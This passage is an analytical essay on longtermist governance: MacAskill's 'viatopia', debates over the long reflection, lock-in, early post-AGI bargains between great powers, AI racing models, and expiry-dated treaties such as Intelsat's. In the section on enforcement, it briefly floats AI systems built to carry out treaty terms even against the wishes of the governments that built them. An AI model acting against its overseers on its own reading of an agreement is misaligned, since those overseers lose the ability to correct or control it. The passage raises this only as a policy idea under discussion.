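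MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which tries to work out the ideal society and aim straight for it. People have been doing this since Plato, and later generations have usually found the results appalling. He also contrasts it with solving problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism" and which MacAskill identifies with Popper's method. He sees much merit in this approach, but he expects superintelligent AI to bring many huge problems at once, and people will need some way to decide which come first. For example, they might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down while investing in wisdom, security and coordination.

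One reader asked when the two approaches would ever recommend different actions, since someone who solves problems one at a time also wants people to be rich and safe. The clearest case is probably the choice of how fast to develop AI. A reformer who starts with the most urgent problem will tend to favour speed, because disease kills people now, while a lack of wisdom may do its worst damage later. Still, the two approaches differ more in priorities than in values.

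To describe a viatopia in more detail, MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would benefit a society whatever future it was aiming for:

- Material abundance.
- Scientific knowledge and technological ability.
- The ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition.
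- The ability to gain from trade.
- A very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds conditions that would help a society steer towards the best futures and away from terrible ones:

- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
- People are able and motivated to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments and ideas win out over time.
- Decision-making processes help people realise what they value as fully as possible.
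- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

The lists are provisional and overlap with Bostrom's four conditions for a civilisation that is ready to choose its ends. Most of the goods on the first list would also help a group that wanted permanent power. David Mathers, a commenter on the essay, pointed out that it doesn't cover concentrations of power or wealth. A society could have abundance, advanced technology and excellent coordination because one faction controlled everything, so ruling that out depends mostly on the steering conditions.

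In a footnote, MacAskill defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

This makes the standard very sensitive to how much better the best futures are than ordinary ones. If value has a low ceiling and every surviving society is worth at least 95, a society with a 47% chance of extinction still qualifies. If the best use of resources is a thousand times better than any other, a society needs almost a 50% chance of finding and adopting that use. Two people could therefore agree about everything likely to happen to a society and still disagree about whether it is a viatopia.

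The definition also allows for people who don't judge a future only by where it ends up. MacAskill counts an "outcome" as the whole history of a society, so someone can deny that a future is near-best if a dictator, even a benevolent one, seized power to bring it about. For people who reject numerical values, he suggests requiring a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

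### Which rules have to be permanent?

Arrangements that keep a society flexible are themselves a kind of lock-in if nobody can easily overturn them. The longer the flexible period lasts, the stronger this lock-in has to be. To have a 90% chance of lasting through a 10,000-year period of reflection, the arrangements could have at most about a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any century. The US Constitution has been in force for less than 240 years, which included a civil war. If the reflection took only ten years, a 1% chance of collapse each year would meet the same standard.

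MacAskill now thinks it is unwise to assume the period must be long, because superintelligent AI could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) prefers a short reflection if a short one is enough. Institutions wouldn't have to last as long for a shorter reflection, but people would have to trust AI systems with much of the thinking before they had finished deciding what they wanted from those systems. Ord's version avoids this problem because it puts the reflection before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

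Constitutions are the obvious comparison. Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) suggests studying how people created the US Constitution, the United Nations and several treaties, including how long each took and how they settled the details. Amending the US Constitution normally takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and the approval of three-quarters of the states, so most of it is hard to change but not permanent. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or its basic democratic principles.

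A permanent rule is easiest to justify if breaking it would let some people take away everyone else's ability to change the other rules. Regular elections, free speech, the right to leave and a limit on how much military power one group may hold all seem to pass this test. The US rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent passes less easily, because it was part of a bargain between large and small states, and a country could drop the rule and remain a democracy. The original US Constitution also barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. This protected a terrible practice with the same device that Germany later used to protect democracy.

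Even a rule that passes the test may contain mistakes. Suppose a law on elections has a 20% chance of containing a mistake that would destroy 10 units of value if nobody corrected it. If a simple majority can change the law, people will correct any mistake, but there is a 10% chance that a ruler will use the same power to abolish elections, which would destroy 50 units. The expected loss is 5. Making the law permanent prevents a ruler from abolishing elections but leaves any mistake in place, so the expected loss is 2. If the law is hard but possible to change, so that people have a 50% chance of correcting a mistake and a ruler has a 1% chance of abolishing elections, the expected loss is 1.5.

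These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a flexible society might want rules of at least two strengths. The case for permanence depends on getting the rule right. If the chance of a mistake were 60%, the permanent law would have an expected loss of 6, and even leaving the law to a simple majority would be better.

*Beyond Maxipok* treats leaving out something that good reflection requires as a bigger risk than including too much, because people who reflect well can discard what turns out to be unimportant. That is a good reason to include more at the start, but not to make more of it permanent, since people couldn't then discard it. The essay adds that some ingredients might be "cancerous" and distort an otherwise good process from within.

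It also suggests a gentler kind of stability. People who make decisions well will want their successors to decide at least as well, so they will look after the institutions that make this possible. The essay compares such a society to a basin, which things roll into and don't leave. If people keep a rule because they understand it and agree with it, nobody has to be stopped from changing it, just as nobody has to be stopped from legalising slavery. But a thoughtful dictator who had missed what was valuable would protect his system in the same way, so stability alone doesn't show which basin a society is in.

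Some people would also make certain moral limits permanent. A commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that torture remains possible if the future is kept free, and dreaded being offered a button that would end all suffering but lock in the commenter's own opinions about what makes life good. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares says people should refuse to lock in the moral views of any group, or even of everyone alive today. A narrow ban on torture looks like a reasonable exception, because it would rule out few futures that anybody has reason to want. *Beyond Maxipok* allows that people might be able to lock in the avoidance of certain risks without committing themselves to anything else, but guesses that this would usually be no better than working to reduce those risks directly.

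A broader safeguard quickly becomes the kind of lock-in it was supposed to prevent. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested forbidding later generations from straying too far from the values people held in 2026. The commenter reasoned that if nearly everyone came to want something that people today would hate, some extreme ideology had probably taken over. But the commenter also noticed that past civilisations could have used this rule to make wives obey their husbands forever.

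### When safety and openness conflict

MacAskill's first list includes a very low risk of catastrophe, so his description assumes that people have already escaped much of the conflict between safety and keeping options open. The EA Forum Wiki reports the same objection to the long reflection. To make extinction very unlikely, people would almost certainly have to make large, irreversible decisions about world government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds, which are the same decisions they were supposed to postpone until they had reflected. *An ecosystem of organizations to initiate a "Hasty Reflection"* describes how humanity can't both delay every irreversible decision until it has reflected and delay reflection until it is safe.

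In his replies to Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he would deal with the immediate dangers and build good defences before settling down to think. Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until it has largely corrected its own flaws, such as being bad at philosophy and not realising it. In the early stages, overconfident people might end the reflection too soon or get stuck heading towards the wrong outcome. Ord accepted that there may be traps of this kind, and that "first eliminate all traps, then reflect" is a simplification. But he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. This seems more plausible for gradual changes in opinion than for a coup.

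MacAskill's lists don't rank their items, so they don't directly show when to give up some safety for openness, or the reverse. The footnote is more helpful because it combines everything into one expected value. The next table uses invented figures for three societies. A best feasible outcome is worth 100, while extinction and failure to reach a good future are both worth 0.

| Society | Chance of survival | If people survive | Expected value |
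|---|---|---|---|
| Open but dangerous | 70% | 80% chance of the best outcome | 56 |
| Safe but less open | 99% | 50% chance of the best outcome | 49.5 |
| Permanent regime | 100% | A fixed future worth 60 | 60 |

Only the safe but less open society has both a low risk of catastrophe and more than one possible future, yet it is the only one below the threshold of 50. The permanent regime has the highest expected value, although people can't change anything about it. MacAskill would presumably not call it a viatopia, because it is a destination rather than a waystation. But his definition, which is based on expected value, doesn't exclude it, and with these figures, someone who maximises expected value should choose it.

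On this reading, a low risk of catastrophe and a wide choice of futures are useful signs that a society has good prospects, and neither always takes priority. Anyone who wants openness to take priority would need a different reason. They might think that a future people chose is better than the same future under a permanent regime, a view the footnote allows. Or they might distrust estimates like the 60.

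Some readers thought MacAskill should have put safety first more explicitly. Tristan Katz compared the essay to a cheerful description of a nuclear-powered future written just before the invention of the bomb. He thinks the priority is to delay superintelligent AI until people can make it safe, and that an attractive picture of what follows might give readers the wrong idea. Another commenter replied that the case is different if people can't stop the technology, and that describing something people might want is often a better way to get them to act than telling them what not to do.

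### Could people prevent irreversible steps?

In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) called the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". He argues that irreversible change is common and usually results from many people's small local choices, which influence one another and within a few decades can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, which Hanson thinks would deserve the name "world government".

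Ord considers this a straw man. He told Dai that neither he nor MacAskill has proposed banning all new technology until people have finished reflecting. They want to postpone only radical steps, such as building superintelligent AI or scattering humans throughout the galaxy, and people could take some of these steps during the reflection if they had established that the risk was low or unavoidable. Ord also doesn't want to formalise the reflection, because trying to do so might make people more likely to get stuck.

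This reply makes the proposal much more feasible, but it also means the long reflection would keep fewer options open, because the gradual changes Hanson describes would continue. Over a thousand years, languages, religions and forms of family life could disappear without anyone taking a radical step, and people might lose moral ideas along with them. Ord can accept this if he thinks those losses are small compared with the loss of the galaxy. People who care about everything irreplaceable will think his proposal protects too little.

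The power needed to enforce a narrow ban depends on how many people could break it. In the comments on *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, one participant argued that computers will keep improving until an ordinary person could use a home computer to train an AI system capable of destroying the world. Another replied that governments can agree on limits fairly quickly, citing arms control. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed one in 1972, the same year as a nuclear agreement between the superpowers. The second participant expected major states to be able to build such systems well before individuals could, so states would need agreements among themselves, then rules to stop the technology spreading, and finally regulation and surveillance of companies and individuals.

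A ban that starts as a treaty between a few governments could therefore end as surveillance of everybody. That is a serious drawback for a society that is supposed to let people question its values, since whoever runs the surveillance could also use it against critics. A leading power would also find it hard to reassure the others. The *Long Reflection Reading List* raises the question of how a country that expected to build superintelligent AI first could credibly promise to share power afterwards, and Aldred had found no work on that exact question. One suggestion is to build the promise into the AI system and let other countries inspect the system, though this would probably be technically difficult.

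### Could a reflection last forever by accident?

Hanson also worries that people might never be able to end the reflection. They would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going.

Suppose ten blocs vote on whether to start settling other star systems, and each has an independent 80% chance of voting yes when the time is right. The proposal then passes 11% of the time if all ten must agree, and 88% of the time if seven are enough. But requiring only seven votes also makes it easier to start too early. If each bloc has a 40% chance of voting yes when settlement is still a mistake, a premature proposal has a 5.5% chance of getting seven votes. If its supporters bring it back every generation, it has a 68% chance of passing within 20 generations, compared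 with 0.2% if all ten must agree.

The imbalance arises because the question stays open after every no vote, until a single yes closes it forever. Given enough time, people are therefore likely to end a reflection too early if ending it is easy, but making it hard to end means it may never finish. Real blocs would influence each other, so the exact chances would differ. Requiring agreement in two votes a generation apart would help, provided people learned something in between.

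Participants in the discussion of *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* disagreed about how bad an endless reflection would be. One thought it would be better than AI destroying humanity, or than competition gradually turning people into something with entirely different values. This participant also noted that most of human history was extremely static, so people might adapt well to a world that hardly changed. Hanson prefers even an unrestrained "Age of Em" to an eternal reflection. In that future, which he has described, software copies of human brains do most of the work. He also doubts that the restraints people would choose after reflecting would make such a future better.

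So part of the dispute is about values. But Hanson's doubt about the results of reflection matters whatever people want from the future, because waiting is worth little extra risk if it doesn't improve their decisions.

### Would moral progress continue?

MacAskill once described the long reflection as tens of thousands of years in which humanity would "not really do anything with respect to moving to the stars". The title of *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a 2022 post by Larks that quotes this, sums up a common objection. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could keep such a period going for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment. He also suspects that moral philosophy has to grow out of particular situations.

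There is some reason to agree. Vinding points out in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world* that the line between research and direct work isn't sharp, because people learn a lot about how to improve the world by trying things out. One of Dai's commenters makes a similar point about values. A teenager may sincerely believe that she wants to be a doctor, train for ten years and find out in her first month of work that she hates it. The commenter suggests that society should take small steps, see what happens and deliberate about what to do next. This is close to Popper's method, and works as long as people can turn back after each step.

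Stagnation might also remove the cause of moral progress. Another commenter attributes much of that progress to technology, arguing that machines made slaves less useful and cameras made it riskier for famous people to behave badly in public. If technology is the main cause, a society that froze it could think about ethics for thousands of years without becoming kinder. Ord would presumably answer that he doesn't want to freeze technology. He would allow new tools as long as they weren't radically dangerous, and he would continue the messy process through which philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved people's values over about three thousand years.

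Dai agrees that this process has worked but calls it mysterious, which limits how much anyone can expect from it. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that more time to think won't be enough, because people use morality partly to compete for status, are easy to manipulate, and can't tell how bad they are at philosophy. Ord doesn't see this as a rival proposal, since people could work on such flaws during a long reflection. If Dai is right, though, a society could have all the time, wealth and safety on MacAskill's first list and still be no closer to a good decision.

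### Should the intermediate state ever end?

A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested aiming for "a Viatopia 'all the way down'". On this view, people should never give a final answer about how to live, because even after aeons of thought, a vision that seems grand to them might be narrow. *Beyond Maxipok* also avoids the term "long reflection", partly because reflection may not be a separate phase. People might go on reflecting into the deep future as new questions arise, some in only one part of space. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) allows that continuing reflection may be better than a single process that tries to settle everything at once.

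An intermediate state could last indefinitely without leaving every question open. People could resolve the questions they understood well and keep the rest provisional. The resolved questions would include how to avoid extinction, since humanity almost certainly wouldn't survive an endless wait under a constant risk of it. For example, people might decide to settle nearby stars while reserving most of the galaxy for later generations with better ideas.

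People who insisted on always being able to change course would have to give up any future that requires a permanent commitment. That could include the best one, if the best use of resources required a civilisation to devote everything to it and never reconsider. Suppose such a commitment is worth 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a civilisation that always stays flexible is worth 90. Commitment is better only if people are more than 90% sure they have found the right answer. If staying flexible is instead worth only 50, they need to be only more than 50% sure. The reader's proposal therefore seems sensible as long as life in the intermediate state can be nearly as good as anything that might follow it.

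### Is it easier to agree on than a utopia?

Aiming for an intermediate state is partly a political strategy. Arel identifies two obstacles to thorough reflection on the future: getting people to agree to reflect before they make changes that are hard to reverse, and later getting them to act on the result. Few people want to spend their lives maximising the value of the distant future. But most are content once their main needs are met, and with advanced AI a viatopia could give them good health, wealth and education almost at once. Arel hopes that such a society would then become wiser on its own, until people were ready to think about larger questions and act on the answers.

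MacAskill mentions a similar argument by the engineer Eric Drexler in the footnotes. If AI makes everyone far richer, most people will gain much more by ensuring this happens than by fighting for a larger share. That gives groups with different visions a reason to cooperate. The argument is less persuasive to people who want to be ahead of their rivals, because they gain nothing when both sides become a hundred times richer. Dai thinks such motives are a huge part of human psychology and that people who plan for the long-term future hardly ever discuss them.

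A country might also become uncompetitive, Arel warns, if it adopted a viatopia alone while others developed AI with fewer restraints. An agreement would therefore need to be international, but the countries closest to winning the AI race would have the least reason to sign.

Existing institutions might reduce how much people have to agree on. One of MacAskill's readers proposed relying on markets, with laws against monopoly and taxes on activities that harm others, and letting the best future emerge without anybody designing it. Ord replied that economic theory doesn't show that markets maximise welfare. Under ideal conditions, they reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, but one person could be doing extremely well while billions remain poor. The reader agreed that reaching a good outcome may also take radical redistribution. People who accept markets would therefore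 still have to agree on who gets what.

Mathers raised a more basic doubt, asking why people would be any better at describing viatopia if they are bad at describing utopia. The answer seems to depend on which feature of viatopia they are describing. A person doesn't need to know which society is best to see that engineered pandemics would be bad for nearly every society, just as the teenager doesn't need to choose a career to see that she should learn to read. It is much harder to say which methods of deliberation lead people to accept better arguments.

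Another reader of Forethought's newsletter thought that even hoping for a useful consensus was a kind of utopianism, because most people are unwilling or unable to discuss such questions and the rest can't agree on anything important. Dai objects that people already disagree about which arguments are better, so they may need a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy itself works that everyone finds convincing. Without one, rival groups could all sign an agreement to let the best arguments win, each expecting its own arguments to win.

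## When is it better to commit early, and can commitments be made temporary?

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows the outcome. Rival groups may all agree to abide by the best arguments while each expects to win, but a group that already knew it would lose would refuse. People who postpone every lasting commitment until they have learned more will miss the chance to make such agreements.

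Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues against waiting in the years around an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. It compares early agreements to insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards they have nothing to trade.

### A bargain between two powers

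Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

Forethought assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, so each tenfold increase adds the same utility. On a base-10 scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and one unit is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each power should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 100 units, and the equal split gives each of them 5,000.

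The gain from a deal shrinks as one power becomes more likely to win. In the next table, the surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each power receives just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the gamble.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal | Smallest share the favourite would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 1% |
| 80% | 8,409 | 16% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 40% |
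| 95% | 3,688 | 63% |
| 99% | 879 | 91% |

Waiting for news reduces the surplus on average, even if one power is already ahead. If the favourite's chance is 80% today and news will move it to either 70% or 90%, the expected surplus falls from 8,409 to 7,685. The favourite may want to wait for better terms, but the other power can offer it a larger share if it signs now.

In the regime example, people who waited could use what they learned to make a better choice. Here, by waiting, the powers learn which of them will win, and the winner then has no reason to share.

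The size of the gain depends on the assumption about utility and on how much the loser keeps. To a risk-neutral power, the gamble is worth about 5,000 units, so the equal split adds nothing. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth 1,000 units to each power under the original utility assumption, ten times as much as before. The case for an early deal is therefore strongest when defeat would be nearly total and both governments fear it more than they want to dominate.

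Other people also have reasons to welcome the deal. With two independent powers, people could compare different systems and perhaps leave one for the other, whereas a single autocrat could impose one set of values on everybody. But a permanent division of resources is a kind of lock-in, and MacAskill and Assadi list the division of space among their main worries. To prevent one power from taking away almost every option, the deal gives up the option of dividing resources differently later.

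### Bargains about how much there will be and what matters

Two people can also make a deal because they value resources differently in different circumstances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people will be able to buy resources in space. Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if they can and 10 if they can't. Annie is risk-neutral, so this prospect is worth 55 units to her. Bob has logarithmic utility, so it is worth about 32 to him. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if people can buy resources in space, and that she will pay him 8 if they can't. The prospect is then worth 66 to Annie and about 35 to Bob.

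Other deals depend on moral questions. Suppose Ava and Ben each expect to have 50 units of resources whatever happens. They think there is a 10% chance that the value of a future depends on the total wellbeing in it, in which case Ava believes each unit could do a hundred times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. He agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if that view is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, while the good Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. They might agree in advance on a question and a date, then ask an AI system they both trust to decide which view is correct.

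A long reflection that settled the moral question first would make this trade impossible, which is a real disadvantage of waiting. But Ben may be making a mistake by trading early. If he becomes convinced that total wellbeing is what matters, he may wish he still had the resources he sold. Forethought treats this risk as the main objection to early deals. Societies don't let children sign long-term employment contracts for a similar reason, because children may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich.

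### Safeguards and enforcement

Forethought suggests several safeguards. People might have to show that they understand a deal before they sign it, and courts could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. A deal could settle who owns resources without settling how they may be used. Society could also forbid anyone from committing more than, say, 10% of what they might own in future.

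A cap of this size would preserve much of the benefit if the two powers adopted it. Suppose they agree only that the winner will give the loser 10% of its resources. Each then has an equal chance of ending up with 9,000 units or about 1,000. Under logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth about as much as a certain 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal. Even a 1% guarantee would raise the value to about 1,000. A small commitment can therefore provide a lot of insurance, although the winner would still control at least 90% of everything.

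Enforcement is harder, because neither power can appeal to a stronger authority. Once one power is confident it could take everything, sanctions and a damaged reputation no longer deter it. The powers might try to grow at the same rate, watch each other closely and retaliate against small violations, as the superpowers did under nuclear arms treaties. They might also build AI systems that would carry out the terms even against the wishes of the government that built them, or set up a joint military force controlled by such systems. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests that AI agents designed to obey the law would make people more willing to sign early agreements, because such agents couldn't secretly help their owners evade those agreements.

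Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. The deal doesn't have to be completely reliable. With the same utility figures, signing is still better than the gamble if the chance of being cheated and left with one unit is below 46%.

If the deal holds, it probably also makes survival more likely, since neither power has to hurry. But whatever stops a future government from breaking the deal would also stop it from leaving if the deal turned out to be bad. AI systems that could make a regime permanent could also make a treaty permanent.

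### Why rivals might not wait

In the economists' simplest models, nobody else can develop the land while the planner studies it. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) considers what happens when a rival can act first.

Two risk-neutral powers are racing to deploy AGI, which is worth V if it is safe. The chance that it is safe, π, rises with the time spent on safety research. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe that costs each power D, whichever of them deployed it. The leader also pays an investment cost, I. If the system is safe, the follower receives a share S of its value. The expected payoffs are:

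Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a power compares leading with following. If S is below one half, the power prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the chance of safety is 80%, the winner takes all of V, which is 100, investment costs 10, and each power loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Going first is worth 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, while following is worth −200, so each power rushes to deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. Tan calls the range of values for which this happens the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range, because it makes deployment a worse bet without making either power less eager to go first.

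Waiting would be very valuable if the leader and the follower could do it together. If both held back until AGI was 99% safe, their payoffs would be 79 and −10 respectively. By racing, they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99% to 80% and lose time they could have used to decide what to do with AGI. Waiting would protect both survival and options in this case, so keeping options open doesn't always lower the chance of survival.

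The pressure to race grows if each power thinks it is the more careful one. If each believes that its own system would be 80% safe and its rival's only 75%, going first appears to prevent an expected loss of 50. For this reason, Tan expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", might speed up the race instead of slowing it.

Tan considers two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could impose an extra liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system, and collect the money in advance because nobody could pay after an extinction. A treaty could guarantee the follower a share of the prize. The table shows both measures applied to the same example. A planner who counted both powers' losses would deploy only if the prize were worth at least 512.5.

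| Measure | Prize above which a power would go first |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Follower receives 10% | 15.6 |
| Extra liability of 1,000 | 262.5 |
| Extra liability of 2,000 | 512.5 |
| Follower receives about 49% | 512.5 |

Liability must be 2D to match the planner's standard, because a catastrophe costs each of the two powers D. This rule comes from the paper's May 2026 revision. The formula in the first draft, *The Suicide Region*, would have required no liability in a winner-takes-all race. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much, but thinks smaller sums would still help. It is also unclear who could collect them from a superpower.

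A 10% share for the loser barely slows this race, though the same share provided more than half of the possible gain when it served as insurance. The results differ because Tan's powers are risk-neutral and don't particularly fear losing. A treaty to stop a race between such powers would have to offer the loser almost half.

Tan's result also requires that if one power holds back, the other will certainly deploy. If the rival would instead deploy with probability q, holding back is worth −200q, so going first is better only if q is above 65%. If the catastrophe were twice as costly, q would have to be above about 83%. A worse catastrophe can therefore deter both powers as long as each thinks the other might wait. A 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes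 the situation before a race has begun.

Monitoring could give each power a reason to expect restraint by showing that its rival is far from ready. But it could also show a lagging power that it is about to lose, and that power might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Laws that expire

An agreement with an expiry date might provide some of the safety of an early commitment without binding people forever. Jefferson proposed an expiry date for every law and constitution in his September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He thought the earth belongs to the living, who may use it but may not bind later generations. From a table of deaths by age, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After about 19 years, he argued, most of the people who could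 have consented to a law would be gone, so enforcing it any longer would rest on force alone.

Jefferson didn't think the power to repeal a law was a good substitute for an expiry date. Factions, bribery and unfair representation can all prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. With an expiry date, the law's supporters must overcome these obstacles instead. Suppose that two chambers must agree to any change, and each has an independent 50% chance of wanting to keep a law. A permanent law ends only if both vote to repeal it, which has a 25% chance. A law with an expiry date ends unless both vote to renew it, which raises the chance to 75%.

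In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison worried that a country might have no government for a while if people failed to renew its constitution in time. He thought property would lose value as the deadline approached, and that people who wanted to change who owned what would fight those who didn't. He also argued that some debts benefit later generations, such as those taken on to repel an invasion. He preferred to treat people as consenting to established laws unless they objected, though he liked Jefferson's principle as a way to stop the living from imposing unjust burdens on their successors.

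Both arguments apply to a world government that keeps people safe from bioterrorism. Jefferson's rule would make a bad government easier to escape. But it could also end a good one because its supporters disagreed about the details of renewal, and the risk of extinction would return.

MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). New laws and institutions would expire after, say, 20 years unless people reauthorised them. The limit could also be a certain amount of computation, since AI systems might do centuries' worth of thinking in a few years. He thinks this is most useful where people don't yet know what a good decision looks like, as with the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space.

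### Intelsat's temporary constitution

His main historical example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States wanted to set it up quickly, and in 1964 it accepted an interim agreement with its allies. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the terms favoured the Americans, who began with 60.1% of the votes. In return, they promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, which they expected to favour them less.

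The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) had no automatic expiry date. It required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report, with the aim of having new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. The interim agreement would stay in effect until the new arrangements came into force, however long that took. The new arrangements had to protect members' investments and give all members a chance to help decide policy.

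The new agreement came into force in February 1973, about three years late. Under it, the United States, the dominant member, gave up control. The agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40% and transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself. In COMSAT History's *Abbott Washburn*, an interview about the negotiations, Washburn recalls that the central issue was whether and how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States".

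Intelsat avoided the gap in government that Madison feared, because the old rules continued during the delay. But this also let the United States, its dominant member, keep its advantages for longer. This arrangement preserves a choice only if the dominant member still has a reason to negotiate when the time comes. The United States did, because it wanted to win over other countries during the Cold War and needed their cooperation to build ground stations. A government that controlled superintelligent AI might need nobody's cooperation, and a promise to negotiate would then only postpone its permanent control.

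In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill also draws on Intelsat to propose a project that would avoid locking in major decisions where possible. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* similarly recommends that the first such project have an explicitly interim, time-limited constitution, because the project might accidentally become a world government. For that reason, the date for renegotiation should probably come before the project is powerful enough to ignore it.

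### Does an expiry date lead to a real review?

Governments rewrote the Intelsat agreement, but other well-known cases turned out differently. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years of operation, but no government asked for one when the date came in 1991. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they made it permanent. In 1994 the United States banned some semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and Congress let the ban lapse in 2004.

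These cases are too few to show how often people renew agreements out of habit. Renewing an agreement without much change isn't always a failure either, because people may have thought about it and still want it. But the cases suggest that setting a date isn't enough to make people reconsider. Intelsat's members also had to write a report on the alternatives and attend a conference, and several badly wanted new terms.

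A date can still help by getting everyone to act at the same time. Manulak (2022), in *Introduction*, describes how the reasons to change an international institution often build up gradually, while changing it requires many governments to act together. Governments chose 1992 for the Earth Summit mainly because it was 20 years after an earlier conference in Stockholm. Without that anniversary, each government might have kept waiting for the others.

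### Does a temporary safety agreement deter less?

Forethought warns that if both sides know an agreement will soon expire, they may start racing for a stronger bargaining position, and the agreement may collapse early. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 1 a year to each side, and breaking it brings a one-time gain of 3. Breaking it becomes the better choice once fewer than three years remain. But if each side expects the other to break it then, each has a reason to break it a little sooner, and the same reasoning can be repeated back to the first year. The reasoning is weaker if both sides expect to renew the agreement.

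One remedy is to renew a commitment well before its term ends, which Madison noted legislators would have to do. Another is to replace the end date with a condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* proposes halting work on superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Countries would then have no known final year in which to cheat, but somebody would have to decide when the condition was met, and the countries closest to developing superintelligence would want that decision to come early.

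Perez (2022) argues that problems such as climate change and AI safety need a commitment that binds both present and future governments, because each generation is tempted to leave the burden to the next. This is nearly the opposite of Jefferson's principle. An expiry date gives each generation a convenient opportunity to abandon the commitment.

Making a commitment temporary can considerably reduce the chance of survival. Suppose two powers each have a 90% chance of wanting to keep a treaty against bioweapons. If both must vote to end it, it has a 99% chance of continuing. If both must vote to renew it, the chance is 81%. If ending the treaty would add 5 percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expiry date adds about 0.9 points at each renewal. That might be a reasonable risk to take to get rid of a treaty that had become oppressive, but it is a large one to take to review a ban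 that hardly anybody has reason to regret.

Expiry dates seem better suited to grants of power than to bans on irreversible actions. People can usually restore a government's emergency powers if they lapse by mistake, but if the same happens to a ban on claiming other stars, the first claims may be permanent.

### Delaying claims on space

MacAskill would like to delay the large-scale use and settlement of space, for two reasons. First, a country or company that seized resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority, because the Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Second, nearly all the resources that anybody will ever use lie beyond the solar system, and the way they are first divided may last.

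A treaty could ban certain claims in space or require other countries to approve them. It might be easier to accept now if it took effect only once the space economy had grown to 1% of the Earth's. A new space law might also require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, unless the travel is purely scientific. MacAskill thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance, since few of the people involved expect rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years.

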